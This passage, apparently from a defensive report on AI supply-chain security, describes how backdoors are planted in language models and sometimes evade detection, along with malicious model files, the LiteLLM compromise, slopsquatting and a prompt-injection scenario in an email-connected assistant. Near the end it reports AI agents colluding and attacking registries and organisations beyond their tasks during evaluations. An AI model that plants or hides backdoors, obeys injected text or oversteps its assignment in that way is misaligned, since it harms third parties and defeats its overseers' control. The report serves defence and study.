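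Bullwinkel's group at Microsoft has since put versions of the same two backdoors into 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Other researchers have studied agents. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that makes a hidden tool call to steal login credentials, but only when the system date is in 2026. An attacker who uses a date as the trigger does not have to get a phrase into the victim's input, because the victim's own software supplies the date. Tests run in 2025 would have missed this backdoor unless the testers had changed the clock.

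### Who could install a backdoor

| Who | What they can change | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An insider at the developer | Training data, training code, finished weights and perhaps the tests | Review by colleagues, and separate control of training and testing |
| An intruder in the developer's or buyer's network | Stored data or a stored checkpoint | Comparing each file with a fingerprint recorded earlier |
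| A fine-tuning contractor | The fine-tuning data and the resulting weights | The buyer checks the data and runs the fine-tuning itself |
| Someone who republishes an open-weight model | Anything in the copy | Comparing the copy with the original developer's file |

An insider is the hardest of these to guard against. Unlike an outsider who poisons web pages, an insider can set *λ*, choose the examples, inspect the result and try again. Checking the official fingerprint won't reveal the backdoor, because the fingerprint matches the backdoored weights. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may also have deleted the poisoned data before an auditor arrives to check a model for, say, secret loyalty to a particular person. Critics suspect China of wanting backdoors in models made there, and a government with that aim could also work through insiders.

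A contractor needs less skill to hide behaviour in a model's weights than an insider at the developer does. The buyer has paid the contractor to change the weights, so a difference between the delivered model and the base model is not evidence of tampering. The contractor may also need little data, since Hughes's training sets contained fewer than 3,000 examples in all. Some of Microsoft's backdoored models used only a small adapter, which takes much less computing power than changing all the weights.

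Republishing is the cheapest route because the attacker starts from a good model that someone else paid to train. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the high cost of training encourages people to share models, so one compromised copy can reach many users. Many republished models are legitimate conversions that run on smaller machines, but their fingerprints, like those of tampered copies, differ from the original's. A buyer who needs a smaller version should therefore do its own conversion from the original file.

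### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model can also pick up unwanted behaviour from another model's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that appeared to refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers, and with more worrying traits.

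It occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, and the researchers did not find it when the base models were different. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from weights *θ*₀ and the teacher's training moves it to *θ*₀ + *Δ*, where *Δ* is small. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* records how each output changes with each weight. One step of training to imitate those outputs moves the student by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own is

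*Δ*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η*‖*JΔ*‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and usually moves some way towards it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer applies.

The formula also suggests that a well-hidden backdoor may be harder to pass on than a general preference. If the backdoor barely changes the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger, it adds almost nothing to *JΔ* on those prompts. This inference comes from an idealised case, and real fine-tuning takes many steps.

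A contractor who generates training data with a modified version of the army's own base model would meet the conditions for subliminal learning. Using a teacher model from another family removes that risk, but not every similar risk. In the Phantom Transfer experiment by Draganov and colleagues, which used short everyday answers instead of numbers, a preference for the United Kingdom also passed to models from other families.

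### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the hypothetical army runs 10,000 test questions through its intelligence assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on such questions is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

The army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on less than about 0.03% of the kind of questions officers will ask, provided the army drew its test questions at random from that kind.

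A trigger lies outside that group. If the model's vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of three, the attacker has chosen one of

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

sequences. A machine that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. The test result would be the same whether or not the assistant had such a backdoor. The 0.03% is no guide to the risk under attack either, because an enemy who knows the trigger decides when to use it, and the assistant may then fail every time.

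Real triggers are often easier to find than this number suggests, because models also respond to inexact versions. When Bullwinkel's group gave its backdoored models random pieces of their triggers, a single token set off the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers. If one token is enough, a tester has only 50,000 candidates to try. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. A list of token sequences also helps little when the trigger is a topic or a style.

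### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a sufficiently skilled inspector could always find a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. It proves that such backdoors exist for two kinds of inspector.

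The first inspector has black-box access and can only submit inputs and see outputs. The company adds a check based on a digital signature, a technique also used to prove who issued a piece of software. The doctored classifier treats some fine details of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Only the key holder can produce a valid signature, so the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the inspector make new ones.

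This proof assumes that secure signatures exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the minimal assumption is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, no amount of querying can prove that a hosted model is free of backdoors.

The second inspector has white-box access and sees the weights, the architecture and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in this case for a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. The model computes many values of the form cos(2π(*ω*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the input and *ω* and *b* are random, and learns only how to combine them. The company follows the training procedure honestly but chooses each *ω* so that its dot product with a secret vector *k* is close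 to one half plus a whole number. Because cos(2π(*z* + ½)) = −cos(2π*z*), adding *k* to an input reverses the sign of nearly every value and so reverses the decision. To notice this, the inspector would have to distinguish the chosen *ω* from truly random ones. That task is called Continuous Learning With Errors, and it is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer, depends on the hardness of a different problem, sparse PCA.

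The theorem shows that a skilled trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient inspector could find. It does not show that all backdoors are undetectable, and it does not cover the usual ways of making them. According to the paper that proves the theorem, backdoors made by poisoning data probably don't meet its definition. The white-box proofs apply only to networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. A large language model has many layers of learned weights. One later proof covers language models but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Another construction puts cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that nobody can feasibly find the trigger, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*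 (2026), it falls short of full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore see that something is there without learning what triggers it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who installs a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger it, cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker could install a rule with a simple secret position and the defender could recover it, but neither succeeded with a rule equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

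A buyer can make only limited use of this result before an attack, because it requires examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the buyer doesn't yet have. Kaneko's proof also concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply to an insider who writes the backdoor directly into the weights. An army that runs its own fine-tuning on a contractor's data would at least prevent the contractor from doing this.

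### Searching a model for its trigger

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the largest public effort to detect backdoors. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020 and examined finished models, because buyers seldom see how a supplier trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two approaches emerged from the programme, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models when the inspector has comparable clean models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

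The executive summary of the TrojAI report gives no overall detection rate. Such a figure would mean little, because a detector that worked for images often failed for language. The teams also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses such as a classifier's reliance on grass to recognise cows. An attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a planted trigger. A detector that reports one has found a real fault, but not evidence of sabotage. The report calls large language models an unsolved problem and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

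Microsoft has published a scanner for language models that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner first gives the model the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Many of these repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output less random and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, so that the rest of the prompt has little connection with the trigger.

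The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code. These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still clear all 13 about once in 18 attempts. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter on a public hub. If 10 out of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

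Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a hosted model. A military user of ChatGPT or Gemini would have to rely on the supplier to run such a scan. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and should be only one of several defences. Bullwinkel's group tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters.

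Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler detection method on models of up to 70 billion parameters. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on some 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These figures are the best a tester could expect, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The tester also has to know which harmful behaviour to look for.

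False triggers were common. In one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes's group could remove most false triggers by also estimating, for each candidate, how sensitive the targeted behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, was to changes in the weights and the input. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity much more than most other strings that produced bad answers did.

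An attacker who knows about such tests can train against them. Hughes and colleagues tried this by penalising any change in a model's internal state and answers on clean prompts, but the method sometimes weakened the backdoor or damaged the model. In the smaller models, a backdoor that made answers hostile still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. A backdoor meant to suppress refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% under normal training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved the model's scores on some general tests.

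### Reading internal activations

A defender can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that a simple linear formula applied to these numbers could detect when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. The researchers built this detector, called a probe, without using the trigger. They compared activations on generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous.

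The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. This figure does not give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the operator sets. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, monitoring an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day would produce 100 false alarms daily, while a real trigger might appear only once in a war.

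A probe can only react when the trigger is present, so it is more useful as an alarm during operations than as a test before purchase. An army that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could install one, but with a hosted model only the supplier has access to the activations. The probe's success may also depend on how the researchers made these backdoors, and an attacker could train a model to defeat a known probe.

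*LLM Forensics* (2026) gave models of 1 and 8 billion parameters a harmless backdoor that switched their writing from English to French or German, then split the models' activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, so finding such a feature is easier than finding what to change to repair the model.

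Activations can also help auditors look for hidden behaviour before a model is deployed. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment from an open copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model, but none of them triggered the backdoor. An auditor would learn from these phrases which subject to investigate but would still lack proof of a backdoor.

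### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. One reason, given in *Sleeper Agents*, is that a model can stop misbehaving on the tester's prompts and still respond to the real trigger. But the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested faded gradually with more training on clean text.

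More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations in ways that encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. In the models its developers tested, the method improved the removal of hidden behaviour, and they did not need to know what triggered it.

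Pruning, which deletes part of a network, is meant to remove a backdoor on the assumption that it occupies a small area while general ability is spread widely. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that suppress refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, which are components that relate tokens to one another, cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With backdoors that made answers hostile, pruning half the network damaged the backdoor and the model's general ability about equally. Pruning 90% of the network reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing, while hostile answers became more common than before.

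For the hypothetical army, replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it. If the army suspects the contractor's fine-tuning, it can return to the original base model and fine-tune it again on data it has checked. This takes days or weeks but does not require knowing the trigger. If the army suspects the base model, it has to choose another, preferably one that does not descend from the first, and repeat the fine-tuning and testing. It can do this quickly only if it has kept its own copy of the fine-tuning data and already has a second base model that runs on its machines.

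## Malicious model files, software libraries and agent tools

A backdoor in the weights does nothing until someone runs the model and the trigger appears, but a malicious model file can run an attacker's program as soon as someone loads it, even if the model inside gives good answers. The attacker can then steal data and passwords from the computer. Attackers can gain similar access through software libraries, servers and the tools that people connect to agents.

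### Model files that contain instructions

Many programs written in Python, the language most AI developers use, save models in a format called Pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects that made up the model in the program's memory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) explains that these instructions can import a function, call it, and alter existing objects. Legitimate models need these abilities to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. On a defence contractor's workstation, those permissions might cover the fine-tuning data and the cloud passwords.

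Weights-only formats such as Safetensors store model weights without instructions for the computer to run. A Safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. A malformed file could still do harm through a bug in the loading program, but programmers can fix a bug, whereas Pickle runs instructions by design.

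A file of weights doesn't include the program that defines how the model's layers fit together. A standard library supplies that program for common designs, but the publisher of an unusual model may ask users to download custom code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only loading shifts the problem of trust to this code. A safe file format therefore gives little protection to a buyer who then runs an untrusted script to use the weights.

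The Keras and Skops frameworks tried to make files that contain a complete model safe to load. They describe the model in JSON, a text format for data, so the files look harmless. But the loading programs called functions named in that text, and Digregorio's group found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code. Both projects released fixes. While discussing one of the flaws in Keras's "safe mode", Google's security team said it would no longer treat that mode "as a security boundary".

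Pickle remains common despite the alternatives. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Publishers of these models included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so buyers who use only well-known companies can still encounter the format.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

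Digregorio and colleagues compared five model-sharing sites and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) looked at 13,466 files in unsafe formats and found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it checked pickle-based files and ignored other formats that can also run code. Hugging Face has since added scanners from two security companies, but Digregorio's group could still upload files that exploited new flaws the group had found, and the scanners did not detect them.

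AI frameworks accept pickle files inside several kinds of archive. A scanner may unpack an archive differently from the framework that later loads it, and so fail to find the instructions it needs to check. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on a set of malicious files that exploited this difference, and none of the scanners could scan any of the files.

Most scanners compare the functions that a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. The same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another, so a strict list produces false alarms and a lenient one misses attacks. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, including all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". About a third of the files with a scan result carried the milder label "caution", and users who see so many warnings will probably start to ignore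 them.

Qin's group built its own scanner, which follows a file's instructions step by step without executing the dangerous ones, then judges their purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the group also assembled the test. The true miss rate could still be about 3% for attacks of the same kinds, and attackers can try new kinds.

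Nobody knows how many malicious models are in circulation. Digregorio and colleagues cite researchers who found 91 on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. They also cite the security company Protect AI, which had reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Scanners often raise false alarms, so the larger number is not a count of attacks.

### Copied and reused names

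People usually choose a model by its name, so an attacker can trick them into downloading a malicious one without breaking into any system. The simplest method is to publish it under a name similar to that of a popular model. Another is to take over an abandoned name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. If a publisher closes its account and the site lets someone else register the old account name, programs that still use the old address may download the new account holder's files.

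In 2022 an attacker took over the account that maintained ctx, a library on the Python Package Index (PyPI), which is the main public registry of Python libraries. The domain of the maintainer's email address had expired, and the attacker registered it and used it to recover the account, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who follows such attacks on his blog. In the summer of 2025 PyPI stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses because their domains were expiring.

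A buyer can avoid most of these tricks by recording the fingerprint of the file it approved and rejecting any different file that later arrives under the same name, provided the file it first received was the right one.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free library that gives programs one way to call models from many suppliers. An organisation that wants to switch between suppliers, as the Pentagon does, needs such a layer. The layer also handles the access keys for every supplier, which makes it a good target for thieves. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week.

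The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that looks for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated system that tests and publishes their code. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which apparently gave them the credentials to publish new versions of LiteLLM. The security company Akamai (2026) describes a chain of such thefts by the same attackers. They appear to have used stolen credentials to tamper with another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS, on 23 March 2026. They reached LiteLLM on 24 March and a communications library, Telnyx, on 27 March.

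Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI but left the project's public source code alone, so customers could not have found the malware by reading that code. The malware in one version ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, while in the other it ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on a managed cluster of servers, the malware tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine.

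FutureSearch, which makes an AI research product, found the malware because the malware had a bug. One of the company's engineers was using a code editor with a connector, a small program that links an AI model to an outside tool. The connector depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version. The bug made the malware start again in each new Python process it created, and the processes multiplied until the computer crashed. The engineer traced the crash to the malware with help from Anthropic's Claude and reported it to PyPI. Meanwhile, someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close a public warning about the malware, and hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. Without the bug, the attack might have gone on much longer.

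Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. PyPI counts 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison cites a separate count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Both download counts work out at roughly 800 to 1,000 a minute, so they differ mainly in the period they cover. The longer figure is safer to use because PyPI runs the registry and gives a detailed timeline, and because LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed the library during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Neither download count equals the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same library many times a day.

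PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version. Many users installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Willison cites a count of 2,337 such packages, 88% of which allowed versions containing the malware. People who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its libraries, were unaffected because the image specified fixed versions.

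One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claims to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and identity documents. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, so the attack reached a company a few steps up the Pentagon's supply chain. There is no public evidence that anyone altered training data at Mercor, but an intruder with that kind of access would be well placed to do so.

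The attackers got into LiteLLM in a fairly typical way. Filippo Valsorda, whose survey Willison summarises, examined 18 compromises of open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing, about five began with stolen long-lived credentials, and four exploited automated publishing systems. In three cases a maintainer had handed control to someone who proved untrustworthy, and one involved an expired domain. None of these methods requires knowledge of AI.

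### Exposed servers and what developers report

An organisation that runs an open-weight model needs a server program to pass requests to it. Some of these programs are meant for one person on one computer and do not require a password. If the owner changes a setting so that colleagues can connect, strangers may be able to connect too. They could submit their own requests, using the expensive hardware for free, or take over the machine if the program has a flaw that allows it.

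*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) quotes a developer who reported more than 1,000 exposed servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images. Their owners had used a start-up option that accepts connections from anywhere, without understanding what it did. The figure comes from one developer rather than a survey.

The same study gives a broader picture of the problems that developers notice. Nguyen and colleagues started from Hugging Face models with at least one download and one "like", followed links to related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and collected more than 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Only about 1% of the discussions contained search terms such as "vulnerability", so they trained a small language model to recognise security discussions, which brought the total to 312,868. They then read a random sample of 753 posts and sorted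 the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution.

| Theme | Times developers raised an issue | Times they offered a solution |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Software and outside tools account for 84% of the issues, but not necessarily 84% of the risk. The largest group, with 325 mentions, covers incompatible files, libraries and hardware, and many of these posts describe crashes with no attacker involved. Developers also report only what they notice, which excludes poisoned documents and well-made backdoors. The shortage of solutions for models and data is more informative. A developer who finds a vulnerable library can usually upgrade or replace it, but the sample contains hardly any comparable remedies for a faulty model. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions referred to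 an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so a buyer who checks only that catalogue will miss most of what developers discuss.

### What agents add

An agent accesses a mailbox, calendar or database through a connector like the one in the LiteLLM case. The connector usually works with the user's credentials, so a malicious one can read or change whatever the user can. A later update can also make a harmless connector malicious, and a user who approved the first version may never check it again.

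Many agents can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. A logistics officer might download a skill for preparing a weekly supply return. Security staff can scan the scripts as they would any other program. The instructions are harder to check because a line telling the agent to send a copy of each return to a certain address could pass for ordinary office procedure.

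Prompt injection can occur without a malicious connector or skill. The model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the results from its tools as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark each part and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model can still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues found reports of models whose templates marked the user's turn with ordinary words, which an outsider could type into a document. Another developer reported that misspelled prompts got past a prompt injection detector.

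Suppose the hypothetical army connects its intelligence assistant to a mailbox. An officer asks for a summary of some captured papers, one of which contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to forward the latest movement orders to an outside address. The assistant has the officer's permissions, so it can read those orders and send email. The attack requires no tampering with the model, the libraries or the connector. It fails if the assistant cannot send messages outside the headquarters, or if it has no access to movement orders while reading enemy documents.

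### Invented package names

Language models that write code sometimes recommend libraries that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the nonexistent libraries it recommends and register malware under those names. Anyone who later follows the same recommendation installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs only an account on a public registry, and neither PyPI nor npm, the main registry for JavaScript, reviews new packages before publication.

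Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the software packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models, which he dates to between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best commercial rate had hardly changed since 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, scored 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared.

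All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and another was registered with malware after his tests.

Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented package name. If 1% of these names later become real packages, about one answer in 3,000 to 4,500 would point to a package registered by a stranger, which might or might not be harmful. This estimate assumes that all the names come up equally often, but an attacker would register the most common ones, so the real rate could be higher. Newer and larger models may do better, and many coding agents can look up a package before they install it.

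Looking up a package's name is a weak safeguard, however. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested smaller models that run on a user's own computer and found that half the wrong names its detector flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI that poorly imitated well-known projects. Churilov's rates exclude such cases because he counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model produced it. A person may notice that an unfamiliar package has no documentation and few users, but an agent with permission to install software may install it without anyone checking.

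### AI agents as attackers

People planned the attack on LiteLLM, but in 2026 AI agents also attacked software suppliers during tests, without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

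In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. One of them, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Willison also links to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May.

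The UK AI Security Institute measured this tendency by placing models in a fully simulated network and recording how often they completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside their assignment. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's usual filters against cyber misuse were off for the Astra tests, and the simulation was built to give the model an opportunity to attack, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from an office assistant.

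These cases still change what a buyer has to plan for. A laboratory that misconfigures a test may now cause an attack on a registry or model hub, with no enemy involved. An armed force that gives its own agents network access and a demanding goal could also find that the agents have attacked a supplier or an ally.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Fixing the version of every library would have kept the LiteLLM malware off most systems. A lock file does this by listing each package, including those that other packages require, with its version and fingerprint. The fingerprint matters because files can be added to a release after it is published. Until July 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials could have added a new file to an old release on PyPI, although PyPI knows of no case where this happened. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. It also advises maintainers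 to replace long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly, as LiteLLM and Telnyx have done.

A locked system still needs updates, because old versions have known flaws. An organisation that updated once a month at a random time would have had about a 1 in 280 chance of doing so during the two and a half hours when the malicious LiteLLM was available. Waiting a few days before installing any new release, known as a dependency cooldown, would have removed that risk. The main Python installers now offer this as a setting.

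Cooldowns depend on somebody finding the malware before the waiting period ends. A user who installed the new version of LiteLLM as soon as it came out found the malware in it, and if every user waited three days, such discoveries would come later. Researchers also scan new packages on PyPI, so the delay would still help. But malware that stays inactive for a week would outlast a three-day wait. Delaying urgent security fixes also leaves known flaws open for longer, so some update tools exempt those fixes from the cooldown.

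For model files, the simplest rule is to accept only weights-only formats. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a technician can load it on an isolated machine that has no network connection or passwords, save the weights in a safe format and then erase the machine. This keeps any malicious code that runs on loading from reaching other systems, but a backdoor in the weights survives the conversion. Restricted loaders, which permit only approved functions, are more convenient but often reject legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that one of them, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. A user with a deadline may turn the restriction off when this happens.

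An internal registry of approved packages protects against invented package names, because the installer can't find a package that nobody has approved. However, the person who reviews requests to add packages may approve a convincing imitation. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage when it follows text it should have ignored, but the agent can still misuse the access it needs for its work. Asking an officer to confirm each action helps if there are few requests, but an officer who sees a hundred a day will soon approve them without reading them.

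The hypothetical army can impose all these rules on its own network, where a program that steals passwords would also have trouble sending them out. Its contractor probably writes and tests the software on ordinary connected computers, as FutureSearch's engineer did, so the contract should extend the same rules to those machines. If malware gets in, deleting the package is not enough, because the thieves may already have copies of the passwords and keys on the machine. LiteLLM told affected users to replace all of them.

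## Chips, cloud services and contractors with access

An army can check every model file and library it installs and still depend on machines that other people design, build and maintain. Checking a file's fingerprint verifies only the copy on disk, while the chip uses a copy of the weights in its own memory. Someone who can alter that memory, or who administers the server, can bypass any check on the file.

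| Layer | Access an attacker needs | What the attacker could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | A position at the designer or factory | Add a hidden circuit, or stop deliveries | Researchers have built such circuits in test chips; no confirmed case in an AI chip |
| Firmware and drivers | Administrator rights, a stolen signing key or an unpatched bug | Read or alter whatever the chip processes, or disable it | Real attacks on ordinary computers; laboratory attacks on GPU software |
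| Shared accelerators | Permission to run programs on the same GPU | Read leftover data, corrupt weights or crash the card | Laboratory attacks |
| Cloud administration | An administrator's account, or a flaw in how the cloud checks logins | Copy data and weights, change settings or shut the service down | Thefts of government email; no public case involving a military AI system |
| Maintenance staff | A job with the supplier or a subcontractor | Run harmful commands, or learn how the system is built | Confirmed access, but no known attack |

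### Chip factories and firmware

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) puts its share of the GPU market at almost 90%. Nvidia does not manufacture its chips but relies mainly on TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC buys the machines it uses to print the finest circuits from a single Dutch company, ASML. Google also designs chips, but TSMC makes those too. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore cut off new chips for nearly every supplier of advanced models, and switching to another company's model would not help. Installed chips would keep working, so an armed force would feel the shortage over months, as cards failed and demand grew.

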